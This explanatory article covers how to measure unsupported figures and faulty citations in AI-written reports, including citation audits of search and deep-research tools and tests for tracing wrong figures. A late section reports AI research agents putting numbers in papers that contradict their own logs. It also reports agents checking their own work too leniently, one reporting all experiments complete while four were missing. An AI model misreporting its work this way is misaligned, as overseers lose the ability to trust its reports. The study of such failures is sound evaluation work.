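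The scoring rule also lets some errors through. It ignores the signs of the model's answer a* and the correct answer a, and computes

q = (a* / a) × 10^(−round(log₁₀(a* / a)))

The answer passes if q is within 1% of 1. The second factor cancels any difference in powers of ten, so a model doesn't lose marks for writing 412 where the key has 412,000,000. But if the correct answer is $412 million, the rule also accepts $412 billion, $41.2 million and, because of the 1% tolerance, $415 million. It also accepts a fall of 8.4% when revenue grew 8.4%. Anyone using this method for their own reports would need to check the sign and the unit separately.

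Both models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers ran compressed versions of them, so the 73% is a poor guide to how well a current model reads a table. The drop from 73% to 41% is more useful because it shows how much a test that supplies the right document can overstate a system's performance.

Each T2-RAGBench question needs only one document, but Roig also includes questions that need several. To count or add across documents, a model must find every relevant item, because one omission makes the total wrong. GLM 4.5 answered 96% of these questions correctly at 32,000 tokens. Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 93% at that length to 61% at 200,000 tokens, compared with 82% on single-document questions at the longer length. A total drawn from a large archive therefore needs more checking than a figure copied from one page of it.

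### When figures are the main risk

Other problems are sometimes more common than invented numbers. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, Google's tool for querying a set of documents, on research a journalist might do. The researchers collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked each tool five questions, from broad to very specific, with 10, 100 or 300 of the documents loaded. (ChatGPT's 100-document limit ruled out the largest set.) One researcher then checked the answers sentence by sentence.

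Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one error. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and for Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM. Hardly any of the errors involved numbers. Mostly the models over-interpreted their sources, for example by describing an article as written for a general audience without evidence in the text, or by presenting a senator's opinion about TikTok as fact. A few answers contained invented quotations.

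The percentages are rough because they come from one annotator, one topic and 40 answers. The pattern is still good evidence against assuming that grounded models usually err by making up statistics. In this kind of work, a reader who checked only the numbers would have missed nearly all the errors.

However, the questions were mostly about legal and political arguments, so the models had fewer occasions to state figures than they would when summarizing an annual report. Finding no wrong figures means little unless we know how many figures the answers contained. If the 40 answers contained 100 figures and none were wrong, the underlying error rate could still be 3%.

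Unsupported figures are likely to be the main risk when the output is mostly numbers, when the source repeats similar numbers for different years or divisions, when the model has to calculate, or when a form requires a value the source may not contain. Misinterpretation is the bigger risk when the sources are arguments and opinions, because it matters most there who said what. Many reports carry both risks. For example, a market analysis can have a correct table followed by a paragraph that presents the company's own forecast as fact, and it would still get full marks on a test that scores only the table.

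Citation audits instead check whether a linked page supports the sentence that cites it. They cover figures only when the audited answers contain them.

### How many figures to check

Even when a model's error rate per figure is low, many of its reports can contain an unsupported figure. If 1% of figures are unsupported and the errors are independent, a report with 60 figures has a 45% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99^60).

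Errors in real documents are often not independent. A model that misreads a column heading can put several figures in the wrong year, and a wrong total makes every percentage calculated from it wrong. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 60 figures form 20 groups of three, and each group is either all right or all wrong. The error rate is still 1% per figure, but the chance of at least one error in the report falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. Fewer reports contain errors, but each one that does has at least three.

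Errors in the newsroom study clustered in this way. Hagar and colleagues classed five errors as "alarming", or 14% of the total, which implies about 36 errors in the 40 answers. If those errors had fallen at random, about 24 answers would have contained at least one, but only 12 did. Gemini's faulty answers averaged four errors each. A checker who finds one bad figure therefore has reason to recheck everything near it, especially figures from the same table or calculation.

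Finding no errors in a sample only puts an upper limit on the true error rate. Suppose someone checks 300 figures and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rate of 1% is therefore only just ruled out at the 95% level, and any lower rate remains possible. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in n independent checks gives an upper limit of about 3/n.

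Clustering weakens this result too. If the 300 figures came in groups of three that were right or wrong together, the sample would contain only 100 independent checks, and the upper limit would be about 3%. Checking three figures from each of 100 reports is therefore better than checking 60 from each of five. The checker should pick the three at random from different parts of the report, since people tend to look at the figures that seem suspicious.

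Even if the sample contains errors, the estimate is still imprecise. Three errors in 300 independent figures give an estimate of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. That is enough to distinguish a good system from a terrible one, but not to show that a new prompt has cut the rate from 1% to 0.5%. A fairer comparison runs both prompts on the same documents, including some traps, where errors are common enough to count.

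A model judge makes it practical to check thousands of figures, but when few of them are unsupported, its false alarms can greatly inflate the measured rate. Suppose 1% of 10,000 figures are unsupported, and the judge catches 80% of those but also flags 2% of the supported ones. It will flag 80 of the 100 unsupported figures and 198 of the 9,900 supported ones. The measured rate will be 2.8%, almost three times the true rate, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

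The tester can correct the measured rate using the judge's error rates. If c is the share of unsupported figures that the judge catches, f the share of supported figures that it wrongly flags, and r the share of all figures that it flags, the true rate is (r − f) / (c − f). Here that is (0.0278 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), which recovers the true rate of 1%. The formula is sensitive to f. If the judge flags 2% of supported figures but the tester believes it flags 1%, the corrected rate is 2.3%. Planting errors in a draft measures c but not f, so the tester also needs many figures that a person has confirmed as supported. When the judge flags only a few hundred figures, it is simplest for a person to check all of them and a random sample of the figures it passed.

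## How to audit the citations of search and research tools

Search and research tools choose their own sources. Google's AI Overviews, ChatGPT with web search and deep research systems all read web pages, write an answer and link the pages they cite. Someone testing such a tool can't deliberately leave information out of its sources, and a cited page may change the next day. The tester has to check the finished answer against the linked pages.

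A citation audit has five steps: choose the questions, save each answer and its cited pages, split the answer into claims, judge whether the pages support them, and report recall and precision separately. Researchers make different choices at each step, which explains some of the large differences between their results.

### Choosing the questions

The audit questions should resemble those that people will ask, because how often citations support an answer varies with the type of question. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested four search tools in early 2023 with 1,450 questions each. Citations fully supported 63% of the sentences in answers to Google search queries that had a short answer on Wikipedia, compared with 44% for essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. The paper suggests that when a search finds no direct answer,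 the tool writes statements that have no source.

Some of their questions required working out a number, such as how many Grammys Beyoncé has won without Destiny's Child. No single table cell contains that number, and the tools often responded with a stilted mix of related facts from several pages.

A medical audit called SourceCheckup, which its developers describe in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), found a similar spread. Its 1,200 questions came from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, reference articles for physicians, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. GPT-4 with web search gave fully supported answers to just over half of all questions, but to only 30% of those based on Reddit.

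It helps to include trap questions that contain a mistake. For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) wrote or collected 202 questions for legal research tools, and 22 had a false premise. In one example, a user asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, and the tool offered a real case that another judge had decided. The researchers also registered their questions before the test, so they could not choose questions after seeing which ones a tool failed.

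### Saving the answer and the pages

Google's AI Overviews can answer a question correctly and then wrongly a few seconds later, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 *New York Times* article. The tester should therefore save the full answer with its links, the date and the name of the model or mode, and copy every cited page in full on the same day. If a copy stops after the opening paragraphs, a figure from a table lower on the page will look unsupported.

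Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audited nine search and research tools and could not read about 15% of the linked pages, which were missing or behind paywalls. They left these pages out of any score that depended on the text. Suppose an answer has 100 citations, 15 of them lead to unreadable pages, and 60 of the other 85 support their claims. Precision is 71% if the unreadable pages are left out and 60% if they count as failures. Reporting unreadable pages as a separate category is clearest.

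### Splitting the answer into claims

Liu and colleagues judged whole sentences, which is too coarse for figures. If the cited sources support only two of the three figures in "Revenue grew 8.4% to $412 million and the operating margin rose to 11.3%," the whole sentence counts as unsupported. An auditor who wants an error rate for figures should treat each figure as a separate claim, including the words that identify it.

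The auditor also has to decide which claims a citation covers. Suppose an answer gives revenue in one sentence and growth in the next, with a single link at the end. Liu and colleagues counted only the citations inside a sentence, so the revenue figure would be uncited and lower recall. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, apply a link to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Under their rule the revenue figure has a citation, but the link fails if the page gives only the growth rate. Either rule is defensible, but scores produced under different rules aren't comparable.

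A third choice is which statements need a citation. Liu and colleagues required one for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic". This strictness makes sense for figures, since few readers can tell a well-known number from an invented one.

### Judging support

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. It notes that a normal list of links often shows only whether the source exists.

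Vendors sometimes advertise links to real documents as if they showed that the documents support the answers. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI, but Magesh and colleagues point out that this is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet that standard, even when the case was irrelevant.

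For figures, the second question requires the full matching procedure, including entity, measure, period and unit. In one SourceCheckup example, GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The page it cited discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy. An auditor who checked only the link or the topic would have accepted the citation, because the page was real and about defibrillators.

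Liu and colleagues had 34 people judge the answers, which took an average of about four minutes each. At that rate, judging 100 answers takes under seven hours. Deep research reports are much longer (GPT-5's averaged 142 statements in the DeepTRACE audit), so an auditor may have to check a random sample of claims from each report.

Larger audits use language models to judge citations. The SourceCheckup team used GPT-4 to judge more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, after finding that it agreed with the consensus of physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other. Venkit and colleagues used GPT-5 for about 80,000 judgments. On 100 items that people also judged, GPT-5's judgments had a correlation of 0.62 with the human labels, which they describe as moderate.

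Venkit et al. and Onweller et al. both had the judge compare each claim with one page at a time. With this method, the judge can reject a correct figure derived from two pages, such as a growth rate calculated from two annual reports. To score recall, the judge needs to compare each claim with all of its cited pages together.

### Reporting recall and precision separately

The two scores can rank the same tools differently, as the results from Liu and colleagues show.

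| Tool, early 2023 | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% |

Bing Chat's citations were the most reliable, but about 40% of its sentences lacked full support. Later papers often quote the average recall of 51.5%, but it would be 65% without YouChat, which rarely cited anything. These products have since changed or disappeared, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

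Raters found YouChat's answers the most helpful and Bing Chat's the least. Liu and colleagues suggest that Bing Chat's citations were accurate because it often copied its sources closely, even when the copied text didn't answer the question. Four tools are too few to establish a general rule, but readers' impressions of these answers were a poor guide to the accuracy of their citations.

A tool can also cite sources that support its claims but miss the ones experts would cite. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model write cited briefs on 63 research questions. The model received the papers experts had cited on each question in one version and search results in the other. When it saw 1,500 characters of each source, its sources supported 58% of its cited claims in both versions. But it cited 60% of the experts' papers in the first version and 40% in the second.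 The 58% also excludes sentences without citations, which made up more than half of the model's sentences in both versions.

Auditors should check what a score leaves out before relying on it. In DeepTRACE, Venkit and colleagues measure citation thoroughness by finding every pair of a statement and a page that supports it, then calculating the share of those pairs that the answer cites. The summary of the made-up company would score 100%, because it cites the right sentence for each of its three supported claims. The invented margin has no supporting page, so it can't lower the score. In their audit, YouChat's deep research mode scored 84% on thoroughness, although its listed sources supported only about a quarter of its relevant statements.

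### Results for legal and deep research tools

Magesh and colleagues scored whether answers were correct separately from whether citations supported them. They first marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, then marked the correct ones as grounded (with valid citations), misgrounded (with citations that don't support the claim) or ungrounded (without citations). They counted incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete.

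By this definition, the three legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions in 2024. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers both correct and grounded, compared with 42% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Westlaw's tool hallucinated almost twice as often as the other two. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on at least 17% of the questions, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, so at least two in five of its complete answers were hallucinations. LexisNexis has since released a newer version of its tool, so the rates are dated, but the scoring method is still useful.

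The DeepTRACE audit covers finished deep research products. Venkit and colleagues collected answers to 303 questions, 168 on contested public issues and 135 from experts in various fields. The table shows results for the deep research modes as of August 2025.

| Product | Statements per answer | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|---|
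| GPT-5 | 142 | 12.5% | 79% |
| Gemini | 24 | 53.6% | 50% |
| YouChat | 53 | 74.6% | 72% |
| Copilot (Think Deeper) | 37 | 90.2% | 62% |
| Perplexity | 30 | 97.5% | 58% |

The most extreme rates need caution. Perplexity's answers averaged 30 statements and about six citations (0.2 per statement). If 58% of the citations were accurate, three or four per answer supported their statements. But Venkit and colleagues classed only 22.5% of the statements as relevant, and if 97.5% of those were unsupported, there was only about one supported relevant statement in every six answers. Most of the accurate citations would then have to belong to statements the judge considered irrelevant, a category meant mainly for introductions and closing remarks. Gemini's citation accuracy is also 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text. The audit is good evidence that the products differed widely and that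 citations often failed, but the exact rates are less reliable.

Onweller and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers tested models instead of products, running 14 of them in the same research agent on 130 questions. They scored each citation on whether the link worked, the page was relevant, and the page supported the facts in the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. Support was much lower, ranging from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was clearest for GPT-5.4. Almost all its links worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but only 48% supported the claim.

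Support scores fell as the models searched more. With a limit of two tool calls (searches and similar actions), about 79% of GPT-5.4's citations and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's passed the fact check. At ten calls the rates were 46% and 74%, and at 150 they were 17% and 58%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model confuses facts from many pages. This is plausible, but their method may exaggerate the drop. A model that has read more pages can write more sentences that combine facts from several of them, and a judge that checks one page at a time would reject those sentences even when they are sound. An audit that compares tools should record how much each one searched.

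These deep research audits judge only the finished report, while Hirsch and colleagues also trace errors to the agent that made them.

None of these audits gives a separate error rate for figures. Onweller and colleagues told their judge to examine numbers and dates, but scored them together with other facts. Magesh and colleagues come closest, with 30 factual questions, some of which ask for the year of a case. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) does check figures specifically, but in papers written by AI research agents, where it compares the values with the agents' own experimental results. There can be thousands of these results, and many contain the same value for different quantities, so finding a matching number is not enough to confirm a figure. The researchers tested their checker against labels from people who had not seen its verdicts. A simple improvement to audits of web tools would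 be to tag every claim that contains a figure and score those claims separately.

### Why Google's answers became more accurate but harder to check

The *New York Times* asked the AI company Oumi to test Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and repeated them in February 2026 after an upgrade to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of factual questions with known answers. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the newspaper reported that the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%.

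According to *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), software took a screenshot of each overview, converted it to text and downloaded the cited passages. GPT-5 compared the answer with the answer key, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the passages supported each claim.

Webb also describes the 37% and 56% differently, as shares of all answers, correct or not, in a comparison of 158 searches for which Oumi had usable overviews and citations in both rounds.

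| Result for the same 158 searches | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |

The figures in the last row would be about 42% and 60% as shares of the correct answers alone, so the newspaper's description seems slightly wrong, although the share rises either way. With only 158 searches, the rise of 19 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. In the larger set of 1,609 Gemini 3 answers that Oumi could assess, 842 of the 1,472 correct answers, or 57%, had at least one unsupported claim.

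Both trends are possible because the two scores test different things. Accuracy depends only on whether the overview gets the requested fact right, while full support depends on whether the cited passages back every claim in it. Suppose someone asks for the made-up company's revenue, and the overview correctly gives $412 million but adds that operating margin rose to 11.3%, which the cited passages don't support. The answer is accurate but not fully supported. The Gemini 3 overviews contained about three claims each, and the cited passages supported 67% of the claims. At that rate, it is unsurprising that more than half of the answers had at least one unsupported claim.

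The requested fact can also be correct when the cited pages don't support it. A newer model may answer more questions correctly from memory, which would raise accuracy even if the search found no better pages. Oumi's results can't show how much of the change came from memory and how much from extra details.

The method may also overstate the problem. Oumi assessed only overviews whose citations all linked to specific passages, and it checked claims against those passages rather than the whole pages. A figure that appears only elsewhere on a cited page would therefore look unsupported. Webb's team checked HallOumi++ by hand on 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives, but the sample is small.

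Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for, and a spokesman said the study had "serious holes". The objection has some basis. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI included only questions that at least one AI model had failed to answer correctly. The newspaper's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is therefore weak, because it applies the error rate on these questions to all of Google's roughly 5 trillion searches a year. Google prefers its own smaller, corrected version of the test. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by about 3% or less.

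These objections apply mainly to accuracy. Errors in the answer key don't affect whether a page supports a claim. Oumi used the same questions in both rounds, so their difficulty doesn't explain the decline in support. Google has an obvious interest in the result, but Oumi has a commercial interest too. It sells a platform for building models such as HallOumi, and Webb's post promotes it.

In one of the newspaper's examples, Google's overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. Of the overview's three links, a Facebook page gave no opening date, a travel blog was inexact, and a Wikipedia page gave both 1986 and 1987. A judge that looked only for a matching number would accept the Wikipedia page. An auditor should record that the page contradicts itself and look for a better source, such as the newspaper report from the day after the opening.

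### A published report with faulty citations

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on customer service and AI agents. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* checks each of the report's 45 citations. Only five accurately identify a real source. Another 28 seem to refer to a real source but have an altered title, author or date, and 12 are too vague to trace.

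GPTZero also judged whether the 33 traceable sources supported the claims that cited them. Together, the two sets of verdicts show that a reference can be accurate even when its source doesn't support the claim.

| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supports its claim, while 11 of the altered ones do. A tool that checked only titles and authors would have rejected many useful sources and accepted some that don't fully support their claims. Many of the failures involve claims about AI agents that the sources never mention. For example, the report cites a 2019 press release for a Japanese railway's use of AI agents, but the release doesn't mention AI.

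GPTZero flagged two mismatches in figures, and neither shows that anyone invented a number. The report's user numbers for Doctolib, a healthcare booking service, are out of date and seem to come from 2022. The report also cites "KPMG research" for the claim that 55% of chief executives rank AI "as their top investment priority". KPMG's own survey of chief executives put the figure at 71% in 2025 and 64% in 2024, but the 2025 survey calls AI "a top investment priority", a weaker statement that more executives could agree with. The 55% may come from a different question or a different study. Readers can't check because the citation names no document, so the figure, which news stories have already repeated, should count as unsupported until KPMG identifies its source.

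The extent of AI use in the report is unconfirmed. GPTZero infers it from the consistently paraphrased titles and from its own detector, which rated several of the case studies as probably AI-generated. GPTZero sells both that detector and the citation checker it used for the investigation.

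## How to trace a wrong figure to its cause

A verdict of "unsupported" doesn't show what to fix. If the model gave the made-up company's European revenue for the wrong year, clearer labels in the source might help, but they won't if the figure came from the model's memory. If an earlier step of the system had already put the figure in its notes, changing the final prompt may do nothing. Because these errors can look the same in the finished text, you usually have to change one thing and run the system again to tell them apart.

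### A diagnostic sequence

The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The first two need only the draft and its sources, while the other three need access to the system.

1. Look for the figure elsewhere in the sources. The search should cover everything the model received, including passages it didn't cite, and allow for rounding and other units. In the company example, $96 million turns up at once beside the year 2025, so claim 3 is probably a misattributed figure. A match in a large archive means much less, because almost any number will appear somewhere in it. A quick control is to search for neighbouring values too, such as $94 million and $98 million. If most of them also turn up, the match may be a coincidence.

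2. Redo the arithmetic. In the company example, dividing by the wrong year's revenue would explain a growth rate of 7.8%. Coincidence is a risk here as well. Twenty numbers form 380 ordered pairs. If their ratios were spread evenly over the 1,000 values from 0.0% to 99.9%, an invented percentage would match at least one of them about 32% of the time. It is safer to try only mistakes that a person might make, such as using the wrong base or leaving an item out of a total.

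3. Change the source's number and see whether the output follows. Suppose the tester changes $96 million to $91 million in a copy of the passage. If the model now writes that Europe took $91 million in 2024, it is reading the right number and attaching the wrong year. If it still writes $96 million, the figure comes from another passage or from memory. The tester has to change every mention of the number and keep the totals consistent. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a similar edit on maths questions that a model has already answered correctly. It changes exactly one number and skips years, ordinals and fractions, where a swap is likely to break the meaning. Years matter in reports, so a tester would have to edit those by hand.

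4. Remove the source and see whether the figure stays. If the model still gives an operating margin of 11.3% without the passage, the passage wasn't where the digits came from. Changing the company's name as well helps to separate a remembered fact about that company from a value that merely looks typical. If the figure disappears, the result is less clear. The vague remark about margins may have prompted the claim while memory supplied the digits, and deleting the remark would then remove a figure that was never in the source.

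5. Rerun each step on its own input. This applies to systems that search, take notes and then write, and it requires a saved record of what each step received and produced. The tester starts with the final step. If its input doesn't support the figure, that step introduced the error. If its input does support the figure, the tester goes back one step and repeats the check.

A model's output varies from run to run, so comparing one run with the original source to one with the altered copy proves little. If the wrong figure appears in nine of ten runs with the original and one of ten with the altered copy, the alteration almost certainly caused the drop. An error that appears in only one of ten runs with the original may take dozens of runs to diagnose.

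### When memory overrides the source

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) ran the third and fourth tests on a large scale. They collected 1,294 questions, of which 878 asked for a drug dosage, a sports record, a figure from the news or a year. The rest asked for names and places. Six models answered each question without a document, which showed what they remembered, and again with the page that contained the answer. The researchers then altered the pages, multiplying dosages, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century.

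The table covers cases where the page was right and the model's memory was wrong, and cases where the model's memory was right and the page contained a planted error.

| Model | Page right: answered from memory | Page right: gave neither answer | Page altered: answered from memory | Page altered: gave neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.2% | 5.7% | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.1% | 6.8% | 43.6% | 16.3% |
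| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.4% | 6.6% | 38.8% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 5.6% | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7% | 10.2% | 23.7% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3 | 4.1% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 26.3% |

When given a correct page, the models stuck to a wrong answer from memory in 4% to 7% of cases. When the page had been altered to contain an error, they answered from memory far more often. Wu and colleagues count those answers as successes because the model avoided the error, but they are unsupported as reports of what the page states. Claude Opus, which had the best overall score on the benchmark, departed from the altered page in 69% of cases.

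Real documents rarely contain planted errors, so the 4% to 7% is closer to normal use. But a model can't reliably distinguish a planted error from a surprising but true figure, such as revenue that halved in a year, so it may well treat the two alike.

In one test, the researchers asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. It answered 20 mg from memory, but the source page gave 30 mg. When given the page, it answered 30 mg, and when the researchers changed the page's figure to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg. When they changed the figure to 3, 12 or 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg, which was neither correct nor on the page.

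Across the dataset, too, models followed the page less often the further its figure was from the one they remembered. A rise of ten percentage points in the probability a model gave its remembered answer without the page also went with a fall of 1 to 4.5 points in how often it followed the page. This is a reason to keep the edit in the third test small, since a model that doesn't follow a tenfold change might have followed a change of 20%.

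When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to the correct one, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% to 92%, but Claude Opus's fell from 94% to 84%. In cases where Opus remembered a wrong answer, most of its additional errors matched neither that answer nor the correct document, so some may have come from the added documents.

All six models are now old, and the standard prompt told them to use the passages but did not forbid them to use anything else. Newer models still do better with familiar material, but they seldom answer from memory. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and prepared 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each introduction by replacing its names, numbers and dates, using rules that kept totals consistent and events in order. Nine models answered questions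 about the original and fictitious versions.

All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, lost 7.2 points on arithmetic and 6.7 on dates and durations, and its error rate across all questions rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. But only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to these reasoning questions repeated the fact from the real article.

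This limits what the fourth test can show. It detects figures the model has memorized, but a model can also misread a document because the subject is unfamiliar, and may then produce a wrong figure it hasn't memorized.

The low rate of outright recall may not apply to altered pages like those in ClashEval. The fictitious articles used invented names, so little in them could prompt the model to recall real facts, whereas an altered drug page still names the drug. Tighidet and colleagues also tested articles in which they replaced only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as the share replaced rose to about half, then partly recovered as it rose further. A mixture of familiar and unfamiliar facts therefore seems harder than an entirely unfamiliar text. The latest annual report of a well-known company is such a mixture, because it contains familiar names and new figures.

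### Copying and recall inside the model

Some researchers have looked for the two processes inside the model. Current language models keep a vector for each token and add to it at every layer. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and some heads, known as copying heads, mostly carry content forward. Feed-forward layers add information stored in the model's weights.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, measured copying and recall in Llama 2 7B, using the hand-marked answers in RAGTruth. For copying, they measured how similar the new token's vector was to the average vector of the 10% of source tokens that an attention head attended to most. For recall, they compared the probabilities of possible next tokens just before and after each feed-forward layer. A large shift meant that the layer had added a lot from memory.

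Answers with unsupported content had lower copying scores in 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads, and higher recall scores in the later layers. Copying heads sometimes missed the relevant part of the source. More often, they attended to it, but the model lost the information while generating the answer. That could explain how a model can cite the right passage and still write the wrong number.

These are correlations, so the researchers also intervened on the model while it processed well-supported answers. They added noise to the copying heads and, separately, amplified the later feed-forward layers. Each change disrupted the model's predictions of those answers more than the same change to other heads or layers did.

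Combining the two scores detects unsupported content only moderately well. Given one RAGTruth answer with unsupported content and one without, the combined score ranked them correctly 73% to 82% of the time across three Llama models, compared with 50% for guessing. Sun and colleagues also tried strengthening the copying heads and weakening the later feed-forward layers whenever the score was high. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful.

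Later work suggests a third influence, the model's own earlier words. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, traced each part of an answer back to the text it depended on. Unsupported parts depended more on what the model had already written and less on the source. Hu and colleagues propose that the model produces a statement of fact as if it were filler connecting one point to the next. Claim 5 would fit this account, since its opening words already required a percentage.

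Both studies used fairly small models. They counted unsupported statements of every kind, so neither gives a result for figures alone. Their methods also need access to a model's internals, so someone using a closed model can only change the inputs and watch the output.

### Real figures in the wrong place

The most detailed evidence on misattribution comes from AI research agents, because their files record the experiments behind their papers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents 15 open research problems, nearly all from scientists with ties to US national laboratories. For each problem, an agent received a paper with its code and data, ran new experiments and wrote a follow-up paper. The instructions set rules of conduct, including that reported numbers must trace to the logs.

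None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check by a judge based on GPT-6 Astra. In 85 papers, the judge found reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. Six of the agents had this problem in 11 to 14 of their 15 papers each, while Claude Opus 5.5 had it in five, GPT-5.6 Sol in three and GPT-6 Astra in none. Because GPT-6 Astra was grading its own work, *Beyond fabrication* also reports a check in which Claude Opus 5.5 regraded the integrity of 30 papers. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the groups of agents (OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight) in the same order but passed 12 papers, while the original judge passed six.

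Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 agent runs and found that the agents checked their own work too leniently in 58. In one of these, Claude Fable 5 built a completeness check from its own list of scheduled experiments. The check showed all 41 experiments on the list as complete, but the list left out four that the plan required.

*Beyond fabrication* then examines whether the bad numbers were invented or misplaced. Its researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. The agents' files supported 158 of them, and 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the 53 unsupported numbers left, 47 were misplaced, meaning they appeared in the files only as values for something else, and six did not appear at all. After the researchers weighted the counts to correct for how they chose the sample, misplaced numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

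| In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|
| Error of 0.045 for the new method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| Fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The fidelity of the baseline method |
| An average over three runs | The value from a single run |
| A result of 0.1000 | A configuration setting |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

The matches in the last two rows could easily be coincidences, which weakens the main finding. The files contain so many numbers that a wrong one will usually match something. When the researchers shifted the last decimal place of numbers from the papers by seven, 88% of the shifted values still appeared somewhere in the files. An invented number would have roughly the same chance of a match, and would then be counted as misplaced. The unweighted share of misplaced numbers was almost the same, at 47 out of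 53 (89%), so that share alone can't rule out invention.

The kind of match is better evidence. Reporting the baseline's score for the new method, or one run's value as an average, is an understandable mix-up that chance would seldom produce. The third diagnostic test could settle individual cases by changing the entry in the file, having the agent write the paper again, and checking whether the number changes to match. The researchers worked from the published files and did not rerun any agents.

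The labels show that merely checking whether a number appears in files like these is nearly useless, since that check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The researchers therefore built a checker that also tests whether the matching entry is the right one. It works in three stages, without a language model.

1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the number in the paper.
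2. It compares words. Let C be the words around the number in the paper, or its row label, column heading and caption if it is in a table. Let E be the words in the entry's label and file path. The entry's score is

   s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

Shared words raise the score, and long, generic labels lower it. The check then repeats the search for the ten values that are 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units above or below the number in its last decimal place. It certifies the number only if the number's best entry scores at least 0.12 and beats the best entry for each of those ten values.

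For example, one paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and a file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". That entry scored 0.38, higher than any neighbour's, so the checker certified the number. The 0.1000 in the table above matched 24 entries, but the highest score among them was only 0.11.

Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 (92%) were supported. But it certified only 23% of all results, and most of the uncertified ones were supported too (57% in one sample and 72% in the other). Uncertified numbers therefore need a person to check them, since deleting them all would remove more supported figures than unsupported ones.

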